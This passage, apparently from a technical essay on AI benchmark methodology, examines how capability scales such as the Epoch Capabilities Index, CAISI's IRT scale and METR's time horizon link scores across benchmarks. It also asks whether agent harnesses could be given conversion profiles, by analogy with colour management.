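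Neither link is precise. Costa calculates that with so few models, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if the difference were at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 shared models for METR's test and 23 for MMLU.

These numbers follow from the standard error of a fitted slope, which is roughly

SE = s / (d√n)

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, d is the standard deviation of their old scores and n is the number of models. For METR's seven models the standard error is about 0.072, and the smallest detectable difference is about 3.5 times that, or 0.25. With 31 models, the standard error falls to 0.034 and the multiple to 2.9, which gives 0.10.

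Costa's calculation assumes that additional models would have the same spread of scores as the first ones and lie as close to the line. If evaluators chose models with twice the spread, about 10 would be enough instead of 31. If the new models came from families that the change of version affected differently, they would lie further from the line, and evaluators would need more than 31. Closely related models would also add less information than the formula implies.

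The method also treats the old scores as exact, although METR's time horizons have wide margins of error. Random errors in the old scores tend to make a fitted line too flat, so the true slope may be steeper than 1.206, unless the errors in the old and new scores are related. Costa recommends a method that allows for errors in both sets of scores.

Even with an accurate slope, an individual model could lie well away from the line, as Falcon-40B did.

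Errors also accumulate when a benchmark changes repeatedly and evaluators link each version only to the one before. If each link adds an independent error of 2 points, four links produce a total error of about 4 points. Colour profiles avoid this because each one refers directly to the profile connection space. The SAT had no such fixed reference, and a study of its scales from 1963 to 1973 found that both the verbal and mathematics scales had drifted. From 1994 to 2016, the SAT's makers linked every new form to four older ones, which made a faulty link easier to notice.

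## Common scales for AI models and how each treats the harness

AI evaluation has no fixed reference to stop a chain of links from drifting, but several organisations already put models from different developers on one scale. Epoch AI pools scores from dozens of benchmarks, including many scores that other people obtained in their own harnesses. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs every model itself, mostly in one scaffold. METR also runs its own tests, but it rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people.

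### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took the two-parameter model from item response theory (IRT) and applied it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to a task's discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−x)] is the S-shaped curve from the IRT formulas.

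Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark. Early language models would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and today's models would score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older common-sense test. Models from the years in between have scores on some easy benchmarks and some hard ones, which link the two ends of the scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with fewer than four scores because these do little to link benchmarks. The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks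 and 264 models.

Using benchmark averages lets Epoch AI include tests for which nobody published the answers to individual questions. But the result then depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would count it twice.

Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* specifies GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. The two anchors have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them.

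Those margins are a few points wide. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* puts GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 (90% interval 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7). The index cannot reliably distinguish between these two models, although it clearly separates both from GPT-5.

In the 2025 version, the formula accounted for about 86% of the variance in benchmark scores. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points. That is small for a scale covering models from early 2023 to late 2025, but it is about as large as the bigger scaffold effects on SWE-bench Verified, so a predicted score cannot replace a test.

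The scale can also change. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a benchmark can slightly change the value of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI may also revisit the two anchors in future. The profile connection space, by contrast, has kept the same definition of white since the first ICC profiles.

### Harness effects in pooled scores

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* groups the 59 benchmarks by where their scores come from. Epoch AI runs 13 of them itself, including GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Scores for another 32, such as Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ExploitBench, come from outside leaderboards. For the remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, Epoch AI uses scores reported by developers.

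In its own runs, Epoch AI applies the same documented settings to every model, but Ho and colleagues note that models on the same external benchmark generally did not share a scaffold. They left out the many specialised agents built for SWE-bench Verified, partly to avoid inflating the scores of the underlying models. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different hosts or levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest.

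The formula shows where a harness effect ends up. Suppose a harness adds an amount h to what a model can do:

score = σ(α(C + h − D))

If every model on a benchmark ran in the same harness and gained the same amount h from it, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls by h and comparisons between models don't change. If h varies haphazardly from score to score, the fit treats it as noise, and much of it averages out for a model with many scores. But if a developer's harness raises its model's scores on every benchmark, the data cannot distinguish C + h from a higher C, so the index rates the model as more capable.

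The size of the error depends on the benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, a harness that lifts a model from 50% to 60% makes it look about 5 ECI points stronger. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If WeirdML were one of ten equally informative scores, the model's index would rise by only half a point, but it would rise by the full 5 if all ten scores had the same advantage.

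Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, so the index does not rely on developers' figures for them. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones. It does not run MMLU itself, so the index lacks this protection for MMLU scores.

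Ho and colleagues also checked whether models appear more capable on the benchmarks their developers choose to report. They estimated each model's capability once from nine recent benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores, and once from ten on which they had not. The first estimate was higher by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but chance could easily have produced a gap of that size, so the check would have missed a modest advantage. Epoch AI lists infrastructure for like-for-like scores as work still to be done.

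### Anthropic's version of the index

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own index, the AECI. It applies Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Different configurations of a model, such as with and without written reasoning, count as separate models.

Only a few models and benchmarks have both internal and external scores, so the two sets of scores are only weakly linked. Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with the public ones for this reason. If its internal tests use a different harness from Epoch AI's, the difference affects the comparison between the two sets, which has the least data behind it. Comparisons between Anthropic's own models rest on many more shared tests.

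Anthropic wanted the index for those comparisons. To check whether its progress had sped up, it divided the recent slope of the AECI by the earlier one and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it split the trend. It was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could raise or lower the score of the new model, Mythos Preview. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for the model, which made its score less certain.

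Anthropic also anchored its first AECI to the wrong version of a model. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic gave the value 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI gives it to the June version, which has the same name. Ho and colleagues' unscaled estimates are 1.81 for the June version, 1.97 for the October version and 2.65 for GPT-5. On those estimates, the 20 points between 130 and GPT-5's 150 cover 0.84 units with the right anchor and 0.68 with the wrong one, so the mistake would make every gap on the scale look about 24% larger. Anthropic corrected the anchor in its next system card.

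### CAISI's scale

CAISI, part of NIST, avoids most of the pooling problem by running the tests itself. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with public weights, CAISI (2026) fitted the one-parameter IRT model to the results of 35 models on the individual tasks of 16 benchmarks. It weighted five fields equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each field equally, so no field counts for more because its questions are split among more benchmarks.

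For tasks that require an agent, CAISI uses the ReAct scaffold from Inspect, an open-source testing framework, and gives every model the same budget. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, explains how it counts tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads its session at every step, so its total input can be many times its unique input. Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 unique input tokens, and rereading brings its total input to 10 million. The run then uses 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 that CAISI allows on SWE-bench Verified. A plain count would exceed 10 million, nearly all of it repeated input. The weights are close to the prices of some commercial models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the price of new input is 17% of the output price,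 and the price of repeated input is under 2% of it.

The set-up varies somewhat. CAISI follows the developer's advice on settings such as temperature, and in the GLM-5.2 assessment it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. For ExploitBench, CAISI adjusted the scaffold to match the benchmark's public version and limited the number of messages rather than the number of tokens.

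CAISI reports ability in points, with 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 90% chance means odds of 9. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, which gives a ratio of

10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should have odds of about 14 to 1, or a success rate of 93%. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5's odds should be 14 × (0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.6 to 1, or a success rate of 61%. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 11 to 18.

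The benchmark scores seem to show a much smaller gap. The last column below shows the same calculation for the average scores in CAISI's evaluation, excluding three mathematics tests on which both models scored at least 96%.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 5.2 |
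| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 4.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.3 |

None of these ratios comes near 14, largely because 14 is the ratio for a single task, and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 99%, 50% and 1% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 14 times the odds on each, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99.9%, 93% and 12% of the time, for an average of about 69%. The odds ratio between the averages is only about 2.2. Both models nearly always solve the easy task and usually fail the hard one, so their success rates differ mainly on the middle task.

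The one-parameter model also assumes the ratio is the same on every task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro is further behind in cybersecurity than in science, a single figure will understate the gap in cybersecurity and overstate it in science.

Because the scale covers individual tasks, it can place a model that has taken only some of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate from part of the benchmark. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and had to estimate its overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone. That estimate has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores, and the margin cannot account for cyber skills that ExploitBench does not test.

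### Two months behind or eight

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI ran its own suite and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The disagreement could come from the tasks, the harness or both.

CAISI ran the model on its own servers and checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a serving fault is unlikely to explain the gap. The check is weaker evidence about the scaffold, because a model can answer GPQA-Diamond questions without tools. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. A model that works best in a different scaffold, or needs more tokens than CAISI allows, would look weaker on the agent tasks than it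 is.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. V4 Pro was one point behind Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond and one to five points ahead of it on the three mathematics tests. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek had reported. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not need an agent, so the scaffold can hardly explain the 17-point gap there. CAISI used a non-public set of those puzzles, and PortBench is also unpublished, so it is harder for a developer to train on similar tasks, deliberately or not.

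Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI's assessment found it well behind the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI committed itself to its suite in advance, so it did not choose tests because V4 Pro did badly on them, but its selection is still open to objection. It built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and outsiders cannot inspect PortBench or run it in another scaffold. That matters more when a US agency is comparing American models with Chinese ones. The weights are also a matter of judgement. In the table of results for V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, a field that makes up a fifth of the total. Two months later, the GLM-5.2 assessment had no abstract reasoning field. The eight-month lag therefore applies to V4 Pro on one reasonable selection of tasks in one scaffold, and another selection could give a different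 lag.

Running DeepSeek's chosen agent benchmarks in CAISI's scaffold, and CAISI's in DeepSeek's, would show how much of the six-month disagreement comes from each cause.

### METR's time horizon

On the ECI and CAISI's scale, the difficulty of a test comes from the results of AI models. METR instead takes it from people. It measures or estimates how long someone with the relevant skills needs for each task, and then relates a model's success to that time with a curve of the form

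P = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of an estimated difficulty. If a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.5, it has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, 73% on a one-hour task and 27% on a sixteen-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability, which METR also reports, would be about 35 minutes.

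Human times resemble a spectrophotometer's readings in that they do not change when a developer rewrites its scaffold. But a model's successes still depend on the harness, so a time horizon describes a model in a particular set-up. METR limits this problem by testing models from different developers in the same few scaffolds, mainly ReAct and Triframe. Shared scaffolds do not settle how to count cheating, though, and that choice made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

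When METR updated its test from version 1.0 to 1.1, it changed both the tasks and the software that runs them, and it retested a number of earlier models. That overlap let Costa estimate that the new version stretches the scale by about a fifth. Where older models are still available, retesting them also makes a conversion unnecessary, although it costs more than using a formula.

Task length limits the scale's range. The longest task in version 1.1 takes a person 30 hours, and very few take more than 16. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used the AECI to forecast horizons of 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that METR's tasks might be too short to confirm them. Its forecasts at 80% reliability, 2.6 and 5.5 hours, were well within range.

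Forecasts like these are possible because the scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both measures, then checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance. This evidence was reasonably independent because METR's results were not among their 38 benchmarks. METR's time horizons are now an input to the ECI, so any agreement between the current scales is partly built in.

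### Whether one number is enough

All these scales give each model a single ability, which works as a first approximation. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

These correlations are still below the 0.866 that Dorans would require for a concordance. If 0.73 were an ordinary correlation, knowing a model's score on one benchmark would reduce the uncertainty about its score on another by only about a third. The wide range of models also inflates some of the figures. METR's results stretch from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Benchmarks may agree less about the latest models, which are the ones people usually want to compare.

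In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI also looked for a second dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variance. The second was only borderline significant. Models that were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics scored high on it, and the five highest scorers were all Claude models. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which makes a small component hard to judge.

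Ho and colleagues saw the same pattern in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can work out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared scores on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond for 34 models from ten developers. The overall correlation was 0.72, but the slope differed by a factor of five between developers. A line fitted to all the models could therefore predict one developer's scores badly, as the LLaMA line did for Falcon-40B.

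Epoch AI considers two explanations for the strong first component. One underlying ability may make a model better at everything, or many separate abilities may rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The benchmark data look much the same either way, but the answer affects how to build a reference task set. If there is one ability, a modest set of tasks could place a model on the scale for almost any purpose. If there are many, the reference tasks have to cover each ability separately, and a developer that neglects one ability will get a misleading conversion for it. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for separate abilities.

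*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) scores each test-taker on four abilities. It started from a comparison between models and people. People find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and mostly do badly on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can reproduce both orders of difficulty. The four axes that emerged were fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests).

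The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But test-takers had scores on only about 6% of the benchmarks, and repeated runs on those data alone produced different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers added two assumptions: that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything, and that a new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on the agentic axis. No frontier model had taken the tests that best define the legacy axis. Fitting more axes requires more data than developers and evaluators have published so far, and a reference task set that everyone ran would fill such gaps.

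Even if one dimension were enough, distances along it might not mean much. In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) argues that most benchmark scores lack natural units. A benchmark's designers choose how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty, so a 10-point gain at the bottom can represent much more or less progress than a 10-point gain at the top. A model that suddenly solves 60 more of FrontierMath's 300 problems may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems share. Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks solves this, because people tend to build them in similar ways, and 20 that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. METR's time horizon is one of the exceptions that have a natural unit, since an hour of human work has meaning outside the test.

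Epoch AI intends its scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability* argues in response that, as with IQ, the modelling assumptions determine the size of each interval. Ho and colleagues' own results support this. They also fitted a version that replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it matched the data equally well. On the straight line, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 60%, while on the S-curve it takes twice as much. The two versions would rank models identically on any one benchmark but give different distances between them.

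## Whether a harness can be given a profile

The Epoch Capabilities Index leaves harness effects in its scores, while CAISI and METR limit them by running the models themselves. Colour management does neither. Each device keeps its own numbers, and its profile converts them to and from the profile connection space (PCS). A harness could have a profile in the same sense only if the parts of the colour system had counterparts in AI evaluation. Most of them do, at least roughly:

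| Colour management | AI evaluation | Weak point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Harness | A harness has many more settings |
| Device numbers | Benchmark score | A score also contains luck |
| Test chart | Reference task set | Evaluators usually know how hard a task is only from other models' results |
| PCS | Ability scale | Evaluators have to estimate the scale from scores |
| Spectrophotometer | Nothing | Nobody can observe a model's ability without a harness |
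| Profile | Recorded conversion for one harness | It works only if the harness affects different models in similar ways |
| Gamut | Scores between a benchmark's floor and ceiling | Evaluators can widen the range by adding tasks |
| Metamerism (colours that match under only one light) | Equal totals from different solved tasks | Results for each task reveal the difference |

The most serious gap is the lack of an instrument that measures a model independently of any harness. Costa writes a score as random error plus a function of the model's ability, the prompt or agent protocol, the budget and the scoring procedure. An evaluator can change the last three but can't remove them. Even a single exam question needs a prompt and a rule for reading the answer, and the three MMLU programs differed in both. METR's human task times don't depend on a harness, but they measure tasks, not models.

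A harness is most like a scanner, which takes in a colour and returns numbers. A technician profiles a scanner with a chart of previously measured colours. The equivalent for a harness would be a set of reference models of known ability, but every estimate of their ability comes from another harness. Evaluators can therefore only measure one harness against another, like the print shop that used its scanner to measure its printer. That can still be enough to convert scores between them if the other two conditions for colour translation hold: the harness gives repeatable results and treats different models alike.

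### Floors, ceilings and equal totals

A model that scores 100% could have any ability above a certain level, just as a clipped red could have come from any of several stronger reds. Scores become less informative well before 100%. If all the tasks are equally hard, the one-parameter model from item response theory (IRT) gives ability as the logarithm of the odds of success. A rise from 50% to 51% is then a gain of 0.04 in ability, and a rise from 98% to 99% is a gain of 0.70, so an error of one point changes the ability estimate far more near the ceiling than near 50%.

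The 2023 MMLU scores have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Three models scored between 25.4% and 26.9% with Berkeley's code, and no conversion could recover differences between them that guessing had hidden.

A benchmark can lose its ability to distinguish the best models while its average score still looks healthy. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined the task-by-task results of 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks, and none solved another 51, so their order depends on the remaining 164.

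The top two entries had each solved 396 tasks, of which 378 were the same, so each solved 18 that the other missed. A conversion that uses only the total must give both entries the same score. In another harness their actual scores might differ, for example if its tools made one entry's 18 tasks easier but not the other's. Hardy and colleagues found signs that this is common. In their analysis of nine agent benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can thus change which tasks a model solves without changing the total much. Keeping the result for every task preserves that detail, much as iccMAX can keep a whole spectrum.

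### Two explanations of the same scores

Suppose developers A and B run the same reference tasks, each with its own model in its own harness. A's model scores 70 and B's scores 62. The simplest description of a score is a sum:

score = model + harness

"Model" here means what the model would score in some neutral harness, and "harness" means the points that the developer's own harness adds. Both of these explanations fit the two scores perfectly:

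| | A's model | A's harness | B's model | B's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 65 | +5 | 57 | +5 |
| Better harness | 60 | +10 | 62 | 0 |

One explanation is that A's model is 8 points better, and the other is that it is 2 points worse but has a harness that is 10 points better. Many more explanations fit equally well, because subtracting points from a model and adding them to its harness leaves the total unchanged. A longer reference task set would make the 70 and the 62 more precise, but it would not show which explanation is right. IRT doesn't help either, because shared tasks show only how hard the tasks are relative to one another, and each developer's results still depend only on the sum of model and harness.

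The ambiguity disappears if both developers also run a reference model. Suppose it scores 58 in A's harness and 50 in B's:

A's harness − B's harness = 58 − 50 = 8

A's model − B's model = (70 − 62) − 8 = 0

The two models are equally good, and A's lead comes entirely from its harness. Both original explanations were wrong, because the reference model's scores in the two harnesses would have been the same under one and 10 points apart under the other.

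This correction adds uncertainty. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the raw difference between A and B has a standard error of 2 × √2 = 2.8. The corrected difference uses four scores, so its standard error is 2 × √4 = 4. With ten reference models instead of one, the standard error falls to 2 × √(2 + 2/10) = 3.0. The extra error is then small, as long as switching harnesses shifts every model's score by the same amount.

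Public leaderboards have much less overlap than this. In Bulut's data from SWE-bench Verified, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of 65 scaffolds ran only one model. For most of those runs, the split in credit between model and scaffold is determined by the statistical method's built-in assumptions. The estimated share of variance in ability due to scaffolds was 38% across all the runs, compared with 14% in the runs where models and scaffolds overlapped. Hardy and colleagues likewise warn that their own method can produce an estimate for two parts of a leaderboard even when no data link them.

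An analyst can compare developers A and B even if they have no reference model in common, as long as each shares one with a third developer, C. The errors in the A-to-C and C-to-B comparisons then add up.

### When two harnesses rank models differently

Reference models cannbe used to convert scores between harnesses if a change of harness does not shift all models' scores alike. Suppose model A scores 70 in one harness and 66 in another, while model B scores 62 in the first and 74 in the second. A sensible conversion must keep scores in the same order, but here it would have to turn 70 into 66 and 62 into 74. No order-preserving conversion can do this, whether it is a line, a curve or a table of percentiles.

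Adding a model effect to a harness effect does no better. The best fit gives the two models equal effects and is off by 4 points on all four scores. If an evaluator used A as the reference model, the second harness would seem to subtract 4 points, and the evaluator would predict a score of 58 for B, which actually scored 74.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led from Princeton University, contains real cases. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, its founders, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), chose nine models and nine agent benchmarks. They could find earlier tests of four or more of the models in the same scaffold for only two of the benchmarks. They ran the missing combinations themselves, making 21,730 task attempts for about $40,000.

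On Online-Mind2Web, models carry out tasks on live websites. HAL used two scaffolds for it: SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, which is built on browser-automation software. The project's pages *SeeAct* and *Browser-Use* list ten models or settings that ran in both, with these success rates in percent:

| Model (reasoning effort) | SeeAct | Browser-Use | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
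| GPT-5 (medium) | 42.3 | 32.0 | −10.3 |
| o3 (medium) | 39.0 | 29.0 | −10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7 | 40.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (high) | 36.7 | 39.3 | +2.7 |
| o4-mini (high) | 32.0 | 20.0 | −12.0 |
| o4-mini (low) | 31.7 | 18.3 | −13.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.3 | 36.3 | +6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 30.3 | 39.3 | +9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3 | 38.3 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.7 | 29.0 | +2.3 |

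GPT-5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.7 points in SeeAct but trails it by 8 in Browser-Use. Kapoor and colleagues note that Claude models tend to do better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models in SeeAct, though GPT-4.1 is an exception.

These ten rows are enough to try out a profile. The correlation between the SeeAct and Browser-Use scores is only 0.07. A straight line fitted to nine of the rows predicts the tenth Browser-Use score with an average error of 7.9 points. This conversion is less accurate than ignoring the SeeAct score and guessing the average of the other nine Browser-Use scores, which gives an average error of 7.2 points.

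With only ten rows from three developers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. *Online Mind2Web*, HAL's page for the benchmark, lists a single run for each combination, and the websites may have changed between runs. But random error in the scores explains little of the mismatch, since correcting for it would raise the correlation only to about 0.09.

Separate profiles for different kinds of model might work better. The four rows for OpenAI's reasoning models all fell by 10 to 13 points, so the average change of any three predicts the fourth to within 3 points. Museums similarly profile a scanner separately for each kind of material. However, the grouping is easy to pick out after seeing the results, and two of the four rows are the same model at different settings, so it would need testing on new models.

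Changing the harness can also affect two models from the same developer differently. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers from their code. According to HAL's pages *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code*, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 23 tasks in HAL's own harness, CORE-Agent, and 19 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19 in CORE-Agent and 35 in Claude Code. Chance could explain Opus 4.1's loss of four tasks, but it is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's gain of sixteen.

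Hardy and colleagues used HAL's data to estimate how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking of models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.63 to 0.95). Both are imprecise. Agreement can be highest on CORE-Bench Hard, despite the reversal between the two Opus models, because scores there run from about 4% to 78%. Scaffolds mostly agree on which models are strong and which are weak, but may still disagree about the best few.

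Studies of SWE-bench Verified suggest the same. Liu and colleagues found nine cases in which the same two models had each run in the same two scaffolds. In six, the gap between the scaffolds differed between the models by more than chance would explain. The order of the scaffold Agentless and an agent from the company EPAM reversed when the model was switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, which moved the gap between them by about 75 tasks, or 15 percentage points. They conclude that a fixed correction for the scaffold cannot recover a ranking of models from these results. Bulut, however, found actual reversals in only 2 of 15 comparisons on the same leaderboard, both between models with similar scores.

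Some of these interactions may come from changes that the labels don't show. EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times under the same name, and the submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. A profile for "EPAM's agent" would need a version number to be meaningful.

### A profiling experiment

An experiment could measure how well a profile would work for two particular harnesses, which can't be determined from mismatched leaderboard entries. The evaluator would first freeze both harnesses, including software versions, budgets and scoring code, and then run a set of reference models through each.

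The reference models should cover a wide range of ability and come from many developers. Costa's calculations suggest that 20 to 30 models would be reasonable for detecting a 10% difference in slope. Every model has to work in both harnesses, which rules some out. HAL has no SeeAct results for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which cannot read the screenshots. Each model should do every task several times in both harnesses, with the runs interleaved so that a slow server or a changed website affects both alike.

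The evaluator then fits a conversion to most of the models, for instance a line in log-odds:

log-odds in harness 2 = α + β × log-odds in harness 1

If β is 1, the second harness shifts every model's score by the same amount on this scale. With α = 0.4, for example, a score of 50% becomes 60% and a score of 80% becomes 86%. If β is not 1, the harness helps strong and weak models to different degrees, which a profile can still record.

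The evaluator should test the conversion by how well it predicts the scores of models left out of the fit. Leaving out one Claude model while fitting the line to five others would be too easy a test, so the evaluator should leave out whole families together. The strongest models should also be left out in some tests, since people most want to convert their scores. As with colour profiles, the evaluator should report the largest errors as well as the average. The conversion is useful only if it beats leaving the scores unchanged, and its error can't be expected to fall below the variation between repeated runs.

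A further test would apply the same conversion to other benchmarks, as the proposal requires. The conversion may not carry over even between two tests of web browsing. In Browser-Use, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat o3 by 9 points on Online-Mind2Web but trailed it by 22 on AssistantBench. HAL did not run AssistantBench in SeeAct, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the scaffold, but they do show that Browser-Use does not favour Claude models on every task. Part of the reason may be AssistantBench's instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers because they were unsure of them.

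The cost would be manageable. Running 30 models on 100 tasks, three times in each of two harnesses, would take 18,000 attempts and cost about $33,000 at HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt. HAL has since found that its website overstates some costs by a factor of two, but long tasks with the newest models could cost much more.

Bulut's work gives an idea of what to expect. He predicted runs that he had left out of the fit from their model and scaffold alone, and compared the result with simply averaging the same model's other runs:

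| Benchmark | Runs predicted | Average error using model and scaffold | Average error using the model's other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36 | 7.4 points | 7.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 102 | 4.1 points | 4.9 points |

Allowing for the scaffold therefore reduced the error by less than a point on one benchmark and not at all on the other. A planned experiment could do better, because Bulut had few runs for most scaffolds and no control over their versions. But his simulations suggest a limit to the improvement. The error for untried pairs was about 5 points when the effects of particular pairings were small, and 14 or 15 when they were large. Running more of the possible pairs reduced the error, but adding tasks hardly helped.

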